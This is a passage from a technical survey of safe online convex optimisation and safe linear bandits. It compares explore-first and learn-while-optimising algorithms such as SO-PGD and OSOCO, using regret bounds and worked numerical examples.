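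When there are several constraints, the learner may be told only the name of one, such as the limit that seemed most at risk to an operator. Sridharan and Yoo suggest a model in which constraint i is reported with probability proportional to e^{f_i}. They say that logistic regression over all the constraints then gives regret bounds, but they do not state a theorem.

The model needs a further assumption, because adding the same amount to every f_i leaves all the probabilities unchanged. Consider two constraints, a₁x ≤ 0.5 and a₂x ≤ 0.5, with x between 0 and 1. If a₁ = 0.5 and a₂ = 0, every action is feasible. If a₁ = 1 and a₂ = 0.5, only actions up to x = 0.5 are feasible. In both cases the odds of seeing the first constraint rather than the second are e^{0.5x} to 1, so the learner can never tell the two cases apart.

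One solution is to allow the answer "none" and fix its score at zero. The odds of constraint i against "none" are then e^{f_i}, so the learner can estimate the level of f_i. This is the yes-or-no model when there is one constraint and a multinomial logistic model when there are more. For the multinomial model, *Enjoying Non-linearity in Multinomial Logistic Bandits* (2025) constructs a confidence set whose radius grows like √(Kd log(t/δ)), where K reflects the number of possible outcomes. A per-round guarantee could use this confidence set, but the learner would still need a safe starting set and a way to explore from it.

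### Learning about the constraint from the losses

Amani and colleagues study a learner that receives no constraint signal. The loss of an action x is μ·x plus noise, and the constraint is μ·(Bx) ≤ c, where the learner knows B and c but not μ. Because μ appears in both, the learner can estimate it from the losses and calculate which actions are safe. The margin for x becomes β_t‖Bx‖_V⁻¹, which depends on the uncertainty about μ in the direction Bx rather than x.

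These directions can be quite different. Suppose B swaps the two coordinates, and the learner has again played (0.25, 0) a hundred times. Its estimate of the loss at that action now has a margin of only 0.07, but the margin for the constraint value there is still 1.81, because that value depends on the other coordinate of μ. To learn about the safety of (0.25, 0), the learner has to play (0, 0.25).

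If the constraint has its own parameter, the learner cannot estimate it from the losses. *Safe Linear Thompson Sampling with Side Information* (Moradipari, Amani and colleagues, 2019) therefore gives the learner a noisy reading of the constraint value in each round, in addition to the noisy loss. The learner runs a separate regression on these readings, with the same V_t as the loss regression because both use the same actions. To omit the constraint readings, a designer must be sure that the loss and constraint share a parameter, and must know B exactly.

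### When the noise is not sub-Gaussian

The confidence ellipsoid relies on sub-Gaussian noise, because its proof takes the expected value of an exponential of the noise, which may be infinite if only the variance is bounded. Suppose the learner averages readings at one action and wants a total failure probability of 0.01 over 10,000 rounds, allotting each round an equal share of 10⁻⁶. For sub-Gaussian noise, a margin of 5.4 standard errors is enough. With only a variance bound, Chebyshev's inequality requires 1,000. (More robust estimators than the average would narrow this gap.)

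Aggarwal's algorithm, LEDGER, allows the constraint to change from round to round. The learner receives noisy but unbiased readings of the constraint value, its gradient and the gradient of the loss. LEDGER keeps a running balance of observed violations and resets it to zero whenever it becomes negative. As the balance rises, the algorithm puts exponentially more weight on reducing the constraint value. It clips extreme readings before adding them to the balance, so it needs bounded variance but no other assumption about their tails. It doesn't require a safe starting action, but some action must be feasible in every round.

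The guarantee is cumulative, not per-round. Expected regret is of order √T, and the expected largest total violation over any stretch of consecutive rounds is of order √(T log T). Safe rounds may offset unsafe ones within a stretch. In the small example with exact gradients, Aggarwal's explicit bound on the largest total violation is about 108,000 after a million rounds, or 0.11 per round against a limit of 0.5. At 10,000 rounds, the bound guarantees nothing because it exceeds the total from playing x = 1 every round.

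Aggarwal also proves that no algorithm can do much better under these assumptions. In one problem, the constraint is always x ≤ 0.5, and the reading is off by +θ or −θ at random. In another, the readings are exact, but the constraint shifts by +θ or −θ in each round. The learner sees the same data in both. Staying below 0.5 incurs regret in the first problem, and any action above 0.5 − θ is unsafe at least half the time in the second. So for every algorithm, either the expected regret in the first problem or the expected hard violation in the second is at least θT/3. With θ = 0.1 and 10,000 rounds, that is 333. Knowing that the noise is Gaussian helps only a little, as regret and hard violation still cannot both grow as slowly as T^{0.99}.

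Those two results use constraints that change over time. A third result covers a fixed linear constraint observed with Gaussian noise, where the learner knows a feasible action that may have no slack. If an algorithm guarantees an expected total violation of at most B, its worst-case regret is at least (T/4)·exp(−4B²/(σ²T)), where σ is the noise standard deviation. As B goes to zero, this bound approaches T/4, so regret is linear, as in the zero-slack trap. Exact gradients do not help, because the learner doesn't know a constant term in the constraint, and the gradient does not depend on that term. Per-round methods avoid the problem by using exact observations of the constraint or a known action with positive slack.

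| Signal | Main assumptions | Usable method | Type of guarantee |
|---|---|---|---|
| Noisy value of each constraint | Linear constraint, sub-Gaussian noise, positive starting slack | Least squares with a confidence ellipsoid (Chaudhary and Kalathil; Hutchinson and colleagues) | Per-round, with probability at least 1 − δ |
| Exact value and gradient | Known bounds on curvature, feasible start | Upper and lower quadratic bounds (Hutchinson and Alizadeh) | Per-round, with certainty |
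| Exact values at d + 1 points | Known bounds on curvature, positive starting slack | Estimated gradients with widened bounds (Hutchinson and Alizadeh) | Per-round at every point played, with certainty |
| Random yes-or-no answer | Correct logistic model, bounded f, suitable safe starting set | Logistic regression (Sridharan and Yoo) | Per-round, with high probability |
| Name of one constraint | Correct logistic model, a reference such as "none" | Multinomial logistic regression (suggested by Sridharan and Yoo) | No theorem stated |
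| Noisy loss only | Loss and constraint share μ; B and c known; sub-Gaussian noise | Least squares on the losses (Amani and colleagues) | Per-round, with probability at least 1 − δ |
| Noisy value and gradients, bounded variance | Unbiased readings, some action feasible in every round | LEDGER (Aggarwal) | Cumulative, in expectation; safe rounds may offset unsafe ones within a stretch |

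## Estimating the constraint first, then optimising

A learner with noisy readings of a linear constraint and a safe starting action with some slack can first measure the constraint near that action, then optimise inside a set that those measurements show to be safe. Chaudhary and Kalathil took this approach in Safe Online Projected Gradient Descent (SO-PGD), the first algorithm for online convex optimisation to guarantee per-round feasibility under unknown linear constraints. Its regret is of order T^{2/3} up to logarithmic factors, and later algorithms improve on this rate.

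### The two phases of SO-PGD

The learner starts with a safe action x₀ and knows its constraint values, and therefore the starting slack s (the smallest one if there are several constraints). It also knows the number of rounds T, the noise scale R, and bounds on the length of actions (L), the length of each row of A (S) and the gradients of the losses (G). It then proceeds as follows:

1. For T₀ rounds, it plays x_t = (1 − γ)x₀ + γζ_t. Here ζ_t is a fresh random vector of length at most 1, with mean zero and the same variance σ² in every direction.
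2. It computes one least-squares estimate of A from these readings, with a confidence ellipsoid for each row.
3. It builds the pessimistic set P from the ellipsoids and never changes it again.
4. In each remaining round, it takes a gradient step of size 2L/(G√T) and projects the result back onto P.

The random vectors let the learner measure every direction. The learner ignores the losses in the first phase and the constraint readings in the second.

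The second phase is safe with probability at least 1 − δ, by the usual argument for pessimistic sets. The first phase has no confidence set yet, so its safety depends on the choice of γ.

### Checking that exploration is safe

Chaudhary and Kalathil set γ = s/S and state that every exploratory action is then feasible with certainty. For one constraint a·x ≤ b with starting value c₀ = a·x₀, the exploratory action satisfies

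a·x_t ≤ (1 − γ)c₀ + γS.

The right-hand side is at most b when γ(S − c₀) ≤ b − c₀. The last step of the proof replaces this condition with γS ≤ s, which is sufficient if c₀ is zero or positive. If c₀ is negative, S − c₀ is larger than S, and the exploration can be unsafe.

Suppose the constraint is x ≤ 0.1, the starting action is −0.5 and S = 1. The slack is 0.6, so γ = 0.6. If ζ_t = 1, the learner plays 0.4 × (−0.5) + 0.6 = 0.4, which is four times the limit. This happens because multiplying by 1 − γ moves the starting action towards the origin, where the constraint value is zero. That lowers a positive constraint value but raises a negative one.

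The learner can fix this error by playing x₀ + γζ_t instead, which stays within distance s/S of x₀ and is therefore safe whatever the sign of c₀. In the example, its highest action is then −0.5 + 0.6 = 0.1, exactly at the limit. These actions must also lie in the known set X. Hutchinson and colleagues avoid the problem by shifting coordinates so that the safe action is at the origin, which at most doubles their bound on the size of the action set.

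Negative starting values are common, because any lower limit on a positive quantity produces one. In one of Chaudhary and Kalathil's experiments, the safe set is the triangle x₁ + x₂ ≤ 1 with x₁, x₂ ≥ 0, and the learner starts at (0.25, 0.25), so two of the three constraints have a starting value of −0.25. Exploration is still safe there, but only because those two rows of A have norms below the bound S = √2 that determines γ.

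### Where T^{2/3} comes from

Chaudhary and Kalathil split the regret into three parts, the first of which comes from exploration. No action can be further than 2L from the best one, so each exploratory round adds at most 2LG to the regret, and all T₀ of them add at most 2LG·T₀.

The second part is the regret of gradient descent against the best action in P, which is at most 2LG√T, as in ordinary online convex optimization.

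The third part arises because P is smaller than the true safe set, so the best feasible action may lie outside it. Each exploratory reading adds, on average, at least γ²σ² to the information matrix V in every direction. After enough rounds, the smallest eigenvalue of V is at least half of γ²σ²T₀ with probability 1 − δ, so the safety margin of any action is at most √2·βL/(γσ√T₀), where β is the radius of the ellipsoids. An action is certain to be in P if its true slack is at least twice the margin, because the estimate may be wrong by one margin and the pessimistic set subtracts another. P therefore contains the safe set with every face moved inwards by

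τ = √8·βL / (γσ√T₀).

Moving the faces inward by τ can move a corner by more than τ. Fereydounian, Shen and colleagues (2020) show in *Safe Learning under Uncertain Objectives and Constraints* that no point of the original set is further than √d·τ/ρ from the smaller set, where ρ measures how far the constraints that meet at a corner are from being parallel. In two dimensions, with rows of length 1, a right-angled corner moves by 1.4τ and a 10-degree corner by 11.5τ. The bound can be too pessimistic because ρ also depends on points outside the safe set where the constraint lines cross.

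The loss from this shrinkage is at most G·√d·τ/ρ per round. Over the run it is proportional to T/√T₀, and the total regret has the form

c₁T₀ + c₂T/√T₀ + 2LG√T.

With T₀ = √T, exploration adds only √T to the regret, but shrinkage adds T^{3/4}. With T₀ = T^{3/4}, exploration alone adds T^{3/4}. The two terms grow at the same rate when T₀ is proportional to T^{2/3}, and both are then of order T^{2/3}, which is larger than the √T from gradient descent. This is the best rate for this two-phase method when the optimum is on the boundary of the safe set, but the calculation does not show that per-round feasibility requires T^{2/3} regret.

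The exact minimum is at T₀ = (c₂T/2c₁)^{2/3}, where exploration contributes a third of the bound and shrinkage two thirds. Chaudhary and Kalathil use T₀ = T^{2/3}, which leaves out the constants. If c₂ were 100 times c₁, exploring about 14 times as long would lower the bound from 101c₁T^{2/3} to about 41c₁T^{2/3}. But c₂ depends on ρ, which is unknown to the learner.

Three details of the bound matter for anyone who wants to apply it:

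- **Probability.** The theorem states a probability of 1 − δ for both safety and regret. The proof supports this for safety, but gives the regret bound with probability 1 − 2δ, because it also needs the exploratory actions to cover every direction.
- **Dimension.** Hutchinson and colleagues quote the bound as d·T^{2/3}, which treats σ as a constant. Since ζ_t has length at most 1, σ² cannot exceed 1/d, and the bound then grows at least as fast as d^{3/2}.
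- **Slack.** The proof requires T₀ to be at least 8β²L²/(γ²σ²s²), so that x₀ remains inside the shrunken set. With γ = s/S, this minimum grows as 1/s⁴, and the minimum T grows as 1/s⁶.

The slack condition can be severe. In two dimensions with β = L = S = 1 and σ² = 0.5, a slack of 0.5 requires a run of about 4,100 rounds. A slack of 0.25 requires about 262,000, and a slack of 0.1 requires 64 million.

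### The small example

The one-dimensional example from the first section has only one direction to measure, so the learner doesn't need random perturbations. It can play 0.25, the largest action it knows to be safe, for n rounds, losing 0.25 in each. The standard error of its estimate of a is then 0.1/(0.25√n) = 0.4/√n.

Suppose the learner uses three standard errors as its margin. If the estimate comes out at the true value of 1, it acts as though a were 1 + 1.2/√n. Its highest permissible action is 0.5/(1 + 1.2/√n), which is about 0.6/√n below the optimum. The regret is therefore about

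0.25n + 0.6(T − n)/√n,

and the best n is close to (1.2T)^{2/3}. For a million rounds this is about 11,300. The table compares it with a much shorter and a much longer exploration phase, using the exact action for the second phase.

| Exploratory rounds | Action afterwards | Regret while exploring | Regret afterwards | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.482 | 250 | 18,300 | 18,500 |
| 11,300 | 0.494 | 2,800 | 5,500 | 8,300 |
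| 100,000 | 0.498 | 25,000 | 1,700 | 26,700 |

Staying at 0.25 for all million rounds would give a regret of 250,000. Gradient descent also needs about 120 rounds to climb from 0.25 to 0.494, which adds about 15 to the regret. The total changes little when the length of the first phase is near its best value, and Chaudhary and Kalathil's choice of 10,000 rounds gives almost the same total. For T = 10,000, the best n is about 520 and the regret is about 370. The million-round run is 100 times as long and has about 23 times the regret.

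With normally distributed noise, the estimate is more than three standard errors too low in about 0.13% of runs. The ordinary confidence interval is valid here because the learner chose all its measurement points in advance and computes the interval only once. So every action is feasible in about 99.87% of runs. In the rest, the learner settles above the limit and stays there because it never updates its estimate.

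The ellipsoid formula from the first section, with the settings used there and δ = 0.01, gives a margin about twice as large. The best regret over a million rounds would then be about 13,600.

### What the experiments show

Chaudhary and Kalathil's main simulations use two-dimensional actions, a square safe set and noise with variance 0.001 on each constraint reading. Each simulation runs for T = 1,000,000 rounds, of which 10,000 are exploration, with δ = 0.001. One set of losses is linear and the other quadratic, both with random coefficients that change every round. In the plots, the exploratory actions and the sampled later actions all lie inside the safe set.

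They average the regret over six runs and divide it by t^{2/3}, where t is the number of rounds so far. The ratio levels off near 20 for the linear losses and 4 for the quadratic ones. Total regret is therefore about 200,000 for the linear losses and 40,000 for the quadratic ones, or 0.2 and 0.04 per round.

Runs with a single value of T cannot establish that regret grows as T^{2/3}, which is what Chaudhary and Kalathil infer from the flat curves. After exploration the set P is fixed, so if the optimum lies outside P, the learner keeps losing a roughly constant amount per round and its regret eventually grows linearly in t. In the small example with 10,000 exploratory rounds, the ratio changes by less than 3% between round 500,000 and round 1,000,000, which would look flat on a plot. If the same run continued to 100 million rounds, the ratio would more than triple. A proper test would compare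 runs with different values of T, each with its own T₀.

A further experiment uses real electricity prices from five zones of New York State. About 100 jobs arrive per hour, and the learner schedules them across five data-centre servers, balancing the cost of power against the number of unserved jobs. It never violates the constraint in 10,000 hourly rounds. This supports the safety claim in a less artificial setting, although the constraint is still linear, as the method requires.

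### Several agents and nonconvex losses

In *Dynamic Regret Analysis of Safe Distributed Online Optimization for Convex and Non-convex Problems*, Chang, Chaudhary and colleagues (2023) extend the method to a network of agents. Each agent observes only its own part of the loss and can communicate only with its neighbours, but all share the unknown constraints. A group of robots or a sensor network might have this structure.

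In the D-Safe-OGD algorithm, every agent explores around the common safe action. The agents then solve a joint least-squares problem by exchanging messages for a number of rounds that grows only logarithmically with T. With N agents, the estimate uses N·T₀ readings, so its error falls as 1/√(N·T₀). If 100 agents each faced the small example and pooled their readings perfectly, each would need only about 2,400 exploratory rounds in a run of a million, and its regret would fall from 8,300 to about 1,800.

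The agents' estimates differ slightly, so their pessimistic sets do too. After each gradient step, an agent projects onto its own set and then averages the result with its neighbours' results. The average may lie outside the agent's own set, but it is still feasible because every result lies in the true safe set, which is convex.

Their safety proof repeats the step that fails for negative starting values, so D-Safe-OGD needs the same correction as SO-PGD.

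Chang and colleagues also use a more demanding benchmark. Dynamic regret compares the learner with the best feasible action in each separate round, instead of one fixed action for the whole run. Their bound for convex losses is of order

T^{2/3}√(log T) + T^{1/3}·C,

where C is the total distance that the best action travels from round to round. If the best action never moves, the rate is again T^{2/3} up to logarithms. The bound is sublinear only if C grows more slowly than T^{2/3}, so it gives no useful guarantee when the best action jumps a fixed distance every round. Poorly connected networks have a larger constant, since information takes longer to spread.

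For some nonconvex losses, the second term becomes T^{2/3}·C. These losses become convex after a suitable change of variables, made one coordinate at a time, that also maps convex subsets of the safe set to convex sets. In this version, all agents first agree on a single estimate, so they share one pessimistic set. Chang and colleagues point out that estimating the constraint does not worsen the rate for a fixed benchmark here, because the bound they build on for known constraints is already of order T^{2/3}.

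### When to explore first

Hutchinson and colleagues have since reduced the regret to about √T under the same assumptions by learning the constraint while optimising. SO-PGD is no longer the best choice for long runs where regret is the main concern.

Estimating the constraint first still has practical advantages. The pessimistic set is final before optimisation begins, so an engineer can inspect it, compare it with other knowledge of the system and reject it if it looks wrong. If the algorithm kept updating its set, the engineer would have to approve the update rule instead. The constraint sensors are needed only during the first T₀ rounds, which helps if measuring is expensive or requires a temporary installation. Each later round needs one projection onto a convex set, compared with 2d for the efficient version of Hutchinson and colleagues' algorithm.

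Exploring first works especially well when the system goes through a test period anyway. If losses during testing matter less than losses in operation, c₁ is small and the first phase can be long. In the small example, if losses during testing don't count, 100,000 test rounds at 0.25 would bring the later action to 0.498, leaving a regret of about 1,900 over the next million rounds.

Researchers still use separate exploration phases in related problems, though often with weaker safety guarantees. *Safe Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning* (2026) allows the learner to violate its constraints by a bounded amount while it estimates them, and with high probability every later policy is safe. This is enough if the learner estimates the constraints in a simulator, but it does not guarantee feasibility in every round if the early policies run on the real system.

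*Truly Adapting to Adversarial Constraints in Constrained MABs* (2026) covers bandits with finitely many actions and constraints that an adversary can partly corrupt. With T^β exploratory rounds and total corruption K, the regret is of order max(√T, T^β) + K·T^{1−β}. Longer exploration again adds more regret at first but gives a more accurate set of permitted actions. If K is constant, β = 1/2 gives regret of order √T, but if K grows as √T, the best choice is β = 3/4, which gives T^{3/4}. Even excluding the exploration phase, the violations may add up to order √T + K, so this method does not guarantee per-round feasibility either.

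The main weakness of SO-PGD is that it discards so much information. In the million-round example, the learner takes 11,300 readings at 0.25 and then ignores 988,700 readings at 0.494, each of which contains almost four times as much information about a. Using them would let the learner move closer to the limit during the second phase and spend less time exploring at the start.

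## Learning the constraint while optimising

Hutchinson and colleagues reduced regret to about √T with Optimistically Safe OCO (OSOCO), which has no separate exploration phase. The learner lowers the loss and measures the constraint with each action, and uses every reading. At about the same time, Sridharan and Yoo reached √T regret for linear losses, as a special case of an algorithm for much more general constraints. Both algorithms rely on a scaling step from ROFUL, an earlier algorithm for safe linear bandits.

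### How OSOCO chooses an action

OSOCO places the safe starting action at the origin, where every constraint value is zero. The starting slack is then b itself, or the smallest entry of b if there are several constraints. The algorithm works in phases. At the start of a phase, the learner computes the least-squares estimate and builds the pessimistic set P and the optimistic set O from it. It keeps both sets fixed until the phase ends. In each round:

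1. An online learning algorithm running on O proposes a point z_t.
2. The learner finds the largest γ_t between 0 and 1 for which γ_t z_t lies in P.
3. It plays x_t = γ_t z_t and observes the loss function and a noisy constraint value.
4. It passes the loss function to the online algorithm and adds the constraint reading to its data.

The phase ends when the determinant of the information matrix V has doubled, and the learner then restarts the online algorithm on the new optimistic set. In one dimension the determinant is V itself, so each phase collects about as much information as all earlier phases together. Restarts add some regret, but there are at most 4d log T phases.

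Every action lies in a pessimistic set, so all actions are feasible with probability at least 1 − δ, however poor the proposals are.

### Why the learner scales instead of projecting

The online algorithm has to search O, which may not be convex because it is a union of convex sets, one for each candidate a. For example, suppose actions are two-dimensional, the limit is 0.5, and the learner has played along the first axis so often that it knows a₁ = 1, but it knows only that a₂ is between −1 and 1. The action (1, 0.5) is feasible if a₂ = −1, and (1, −0.5) is feasible if a₂ = 1, so both are in O. Their midpoint (1, 0) has a constraint value of 1 whatever a₂ is, so it is not in O.

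The pessimistic set is convex, so the learner could project the proposal onto it, but in this example doing so can stop it from learning. Suppose a₂ is −1 and the loss in every round is the squared distance to the optimum, (1, 0.5). The pessimistic set consists of the actions with x₁ + |x₂| ≤ 0.5, and its nearest point to the optimum is (0.5, 0). A reading there gives no information about a₂, so the learner would receive the same proposal again, project it to the same point and incur a loss of 0.5 in every round.

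Scaling instead gives (0.33, 0.17), a third of the way from the origin to the optimum. The loss is slightly higher at first, 0.56 instead of 0.5, but the readings now depend on a₂. With noise of standard deviation 0.1, 36 readings at this point reduce the standard error of the estimate of a₂ to 0.1. If the estimate is about right and the learner allows a margin of three standard errors, it can then go 77% of the way to the optimum, where the loss is 0.07.

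### Why the regret is about √T

Hutchinson and colleagues split the regret into two sums:

R(T) = Σ [f_t(x_t) − f_t(z_t)] + Σ [f_t(z_t) − f_t(x*)]

The first sum is the extra loss from playing the safe, scaled points instead of the proposals. The second is the regret the learner would have if it played the proposals, some of which are unsafe.

To bound the cost of safety, take one constraint and let w be the confidence width at the played point, w = β‖x_t‖_V⁻¹. Let W be the same width at the proposal z_t. The proposal is in O, so â·z_t − W ≤ b. Adding 2W to both sides gives

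â·z_t + W ≤ b + 2W.

The left side is the pessimistic estimate of the constraint value at z_t. Scaling z_t by some factor scales this estimate by the same factor, so b/(b + 2W) is small enough to bring the point into P. The learner uses the largest factor that works, hence γ_t ≥ b/(b + 2W). Multiplying out gives b(1 − γ_t) ≤ 2γ_t W. Because γ_t W is the width at the played point,

1 − γ_t ≤ 2w/b.

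In the small example, when the interval for a runs from 0.8 to 1.25, the proposal is 0.625, the learner plays 0.4, and γ = 0.64. The half-width of the interval is 0.225, so w = 0.4 × 0.225 = 0.09 and 2w/b = 0.36, which equals 1 − γ.

If losses have gradients of length at most G and actions have length at most L, scaling costs at most GL(1 − γ_t) in a round, and so at most 2GL·w/b. It remains to add up the widths. Each play multiplies the determinant of V by 1 + ‖x_t‖²_V⁻¹. After T rounds the determinant has grown by a factor of at most (1 + TL²/(λd))^d, which limits how often ‖x_t‖_V⁻¹ can be large. If λ is at least L², this gives

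Σ ‖x_t‖²_V⁻¹ ≤ 2d log(1 + TL²/(λd)).

The Cauchy–Schwarz inequality then bounds the sum of the unsquared terms by order √(dT), ignoring logarithms. The radius β contributes another factor of √d, so the widths sum to about d√T and the safety requirement adds about (GL/b)·d√T to the regret. Keeping the sets fixed within a phase at most doubles the widths.

The bound requires small widths only at the points the learner plays. SO-PGD has to measure every direction before it starts optimising, including directions that turn out not to matter. In OSOCO, a large width at a proposal means a large loss in that round, but the reading then reduces the width in that direction.

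For the second sum, O contains the best feasible action x* in every phase, so the online algorithm's regret guarantee on O covers x*. If a phase of τ rounds adds C√τ, then N phases add at most C√(NT). With N ≤ 4d log T and C of order √d, this is again about d√T.

An online algorithm needs randomness to achieve sublinear regret on a nonconvex set. The regret bound therefore allows an extra failure probability of δ for unlucky random draws and holds with probability 1 − 2δ, but the draws do not affect safety.

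The factor 1/b makes the bound useless as the starting slack goes to zero. This is unavoidable, because a learner with no slack can be stuck at its starting action.

### The small example

In one dimension, O and P are intervals. The loss is −x, so the best proposal is the top of O, and scaling it back gives the top of P. The learner therefore always plays at its current safe limit:

x_t = 0.5 / (â_t + k·σ_t),

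where σ_t is the standard error of the estimate and k is the number of standard errors in the margin. It starts at 0.25 as before.

Once the actions are near 0.5, each round adds about 0.25 to V, so the standard error after t rounds is 0.1/√(0.25t) = 0.2/√t. With k = 3, the action is about 0.3/√t below the optimum. Summing over T rounds gives a regret of about 0.6√T, or 600 for a million rounds. Exploring first gave a regret of 8,300 with the same multiplier. For 10,000 rounds, the regrets are about 60 and 370, so the advantage of learning while optimising grows with the length of the run.

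The saving comes from the early rounds. Exploring first takes 11,300 rounds at 0.25 to bring the action within 0.006 of the optimum, and loses about 2,800. Playing at the limit gets equally close after about 2,800 rounds and loses only about 30.

Three standard errors are no longer enough for a per-round guarantee, though. The explore-first learner computes its limit only once, but here the learner computes a new limit every round, and a single large error in any round violates the constraint. By a rough calculation, between 5% and 10% of million-round runs would have at least one violation. A union bound fixes this by dividing δ = 0.05 equally over the million rounds. Each round then has a failure probability of 5 × 10⁻⁸, which requires k = 5.3 for normal noise and raises the regret to about 1,100.

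That calculation assumes the measurement points were fixed in advance. The confidence ellipsoid does not need this assumption, but its size depends heavily on the penalty λ. OSOCO's theorem sets λ to the larger of 1 and D², where D is twice the greatest length of an action. In the small example, this makes λ = 4 and the penalty term √λ·S = 4, about ten times the noise term.

| Margin, updated every round | Joint guarantee with δ = 0.05? | Regret over a million rounds |
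|---|---|---|
| 3 standard errors | No | 600 |
| 5.3 standard errors (union bound) | Yes, treating measurement points as fixed | 1,100 |
| Ellipsoid with λ = 0.01 | Yes | 1,300 |
| Ellipsoid with λ = 4 | Yes | 9,000 |

With λ = 4, the regret is higher than the 8,300 from exploring first with three standard errors, so there is no advantage at this run length. Only the regret proof uses this large value. The safety argument works for any positive λ, so a designer can choose a smaller one, which in this example would affect the regret proof only in the first few rounds. Updating the sets once per phase instead of every round adds roughly another fifth to the regret.

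The theorem's explicit constants are much too large to predict any of these figures. For a million rounds, the cost-of-safety term alone is about 450,000, more than the 250,000 the learner would lose by staying at 0.25 throughout. The theorem establishes how regret grows, but a designer has to run simulations to find its size.

The one-dimensional example also doesn't show why the choice of direction matters, because scaling and projection give the same action and every reading is about the only unknown coefficient. In the two-dimensional example above, whether the learner makes any progress depends on which of the two it uses.

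### A version with 2d projections per round

The d√T bound needs an online algorithm whose regret on a nonconvex set is of order √(dT). One option is Hedge, which assigns a weight to each action in a finite list, lowers the weights of actions with high losses, and draws an action with probability proportional to its weight. To cover a continuous set, the list must be a fine grid. In five dimensions, with D = 2, G = 1 and a million rounds, the grid in Hutchinson and colleagues' analysis could need about 6 × 10¹⁹ points.

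Their efficient version replaces the ellipsoid around the estimate with a slightly larger shape that has only 2d corners. A linear function reaches its minimum over this shape at a corner, so an action is in the new optimistic set exactly when at least one corner permits it. The set is therefore a union of 2d convex pieces. All rows of A share V, so extra constraints do not increase the number of pieces.

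The HedgeDescent algorithm runs ordinary gradient descent on each piece and uses Hedge to choose which of the 2d resulting points to propose. Each round takes 2d projections onto convex sets, or ten in five dimensions. The larger shape widens the margins on the optimistic side by a factor of up to √d, and the regret bound becomes d^{3/2}√T. For d = 5, √d is about 2.2, which is small compared with the saving in computation.

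### What the simulations test

Hutchinson and colleagues used HedgeDescent in their simulations, with actions in the unit disc. The loss was three times the squared distance to a target drawn at random each round from the square [−1, 0]². The only constraint was −x₁ − x₂ ≤ 0.8, and the noise scale was 0.01. They averaged the results over 30 trials.

OSOCO was run in two forms, one for per-round feasibility with δ = 0.01 and one for the weaker guarantee in expectation. The second form lowers the constraint limit by b/T and sets δ to order 1/T, so the small margin in ordinary runs offsets the violations in the rare runs where the confidence set fails. These changes add only a constant to the regret bound, apart from the effect of the smaller δ on the confidence set's radius.

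For comparison, they ran SO-PGD and a drift-plus-penalty algorithm by Yu, Neely and Wei, which controls only the cumulative violation. Drift-plus-penalty had the lowest regret, followed by both forms of OSOCO and then SO-PGD. However, drift-plus-penalty violated the constraint considerably, and its regret became substantial when they chose its parameters to keep violations very small. Neither form of OSOCO violated the fixed constraint.

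If anything, the comparison with SO-PGD puts OSOCO at a disadvantage. The simulations used λ = 4 for OSOCO and λ = 1 for SO-PGD, and with so little noise the penalty term makes up almost the whole radius, so OSOCO had about twice the margin for the same data. But the test problem is easy. The average target is (−0.5, −0.5), and the best feasible action is close to (−0.4, −0.4). The line from the origin to this action meets the boundary at a right angle, so moving towards the optimum automatically measures the combination of coefficients that matters. The simulations therefore provide little evidence about harder geometries or higher dimensions.

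### A general algorithm with two oracles

Sridharan and Yoo separate the parts of this method so that they can replace each one. The actions need not be vectors, and the constraint can be any function f* from a known class F. Their algorithm calls on two existing procedures, which they term oracles:

- **A regression oracle** predicts the constraint value of each action. With high probability, its squared errors over the whole run sum to at most a known bound, E_R. For linear constraints E_R is of order d log T, and for a finite class it is of order log |F|.
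- **A learning oracle** receives a set of actions each round and draws one from it. Its regret is low compared with the best action that belongs to all the sets.

The confidence set contains every function in F whose total squared distance from the past predictions is at most E_R, and it determines O and P as before. The learning oracle returns a distribution q over O, and a map turns q into a distribution p over P. The learner draws its action from p.

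Scaling is one such map. To judge maps in general, define the width Δ(a) as the largest difference between the values that two functions in the confidence set give to action a. A large width at a means that a reading there would be informative. For a number κ > 0, the complexity measure is

V_κ = min_p max_ℓ { E_p[ℓ(a)] − E_q[ℓ(a)] − κ·E_p[Δ(a)] },

where p ranges over distributions on P and ℓ over the possible losses. The first two terms are the extra loss from playing safely. The last gives credit for information, with κ as the exchange rate between width and loss. If V_κ is zero or negative, the learner has a safe choice whose extra loss is at most κ times its width.

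The regret bound follows by adding up these terms. With high probability, regret is at most

Σ V_κ + κ·(sum of widths) + (regret of the learning oracle) + (a term of order √T for the random draws).

If the average of V_κ stays above zero under every map, the learner can be in a trap that makes sublinear regret impossible.

The sum of widths depends on the eluder dimension of F. An action is ε-independent of earlier ones if two functions in F can differ by more than ε on it while their squared differences on the earlier actions sum to at most ε². The eluder dimension at scale ε is the length of the longest sequence in which, for some ε′ ≥ ε, every action is ε′-independent of its predecessors. It is at most |F| − 1 for a finite class and of order d log(1/ε) for linear functions.

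Rounds with width below some threshold α contribute at most αT in total. Wider rounds can occur only a limited number of times, because each one provides new information. Sridharan and Yoo bound the whole sum by

αT + 20·E_R·E(α)/α,

where E(α) is the eluder dimension at scale α. In the linear case both E_R and E(α) are about d, apart from logarithms. Choosing α close to d/√T makes the two terms similar, and the widths again sum to about d√T.

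For one linear constraint with a safe ball of radius b, the scaling map satisfies γ ≥ b/(b + Δ(z)), where z is the proposal. This is the inequality from OSOCO's proof, with Δ in place of 2W. Therefore, V_κ is never positive when κ = GL/b, and regret is of order (d/b)√T, up to logarithms.

The best map depends on the problem. Actions in a finite list cannot be scaled, so Sridharan and Yoo have the learner play the safe action with the greatest width until O and P coincide, and then follow the learning oracle. They assume that while the two sets differ, some safe action has a width of at least Δ₀, which gives κ ≤ 2/Δ₀. The learner does not need to know Δ₀. This is a form of exploring first, but it avoids the T^{2/3} rate because every exploratory reading has a width of at least Δ₀, so exploration ends after on the order of E_R·E(Δ₀)/Δ₀² rounds.

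In the general case, the result shows that an algorithm exists but does not give a practical way to run it, because the proof that a suitable learning oracle exists is not constructive and finding the best map requires solving a minimax problem every round. For linear losses and constraints, Sridharan and Yoo give a concrete learning oracle. It runs gradient descent on the convex hull of O, writes the resulting point as a weighted average of at most d + 1 points in O, and picks one of those points at random with probability equal to its weight. Because the losses are linear, the expected loss equals the loss at the average.

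This last step fails for curved losses. In the earlier two-dimensional example, the hull contains (1, 0), the average of (1, 0.5) and (1, −0.5). If the loss is the squared distance to (1, 0), the average has a loss of 0, but both points the oracle might draw have a loss of 0.25. HedgeDescent avoids this problem because each of its gradient methods stays within one convex piece of O, so OSOCO's efficient version also works for general convex losses.

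## When rewards are unknown too: safe linear bandits

OSOCO and SO-PGD receive the whole loss function after each round. In a safe linear bandit, the learner observes only a noisy value of the reward θ·x for the action x it played, and usually a noisy constraint value as well. It has to learn both θ and the constraint vector while playing only safe actions.

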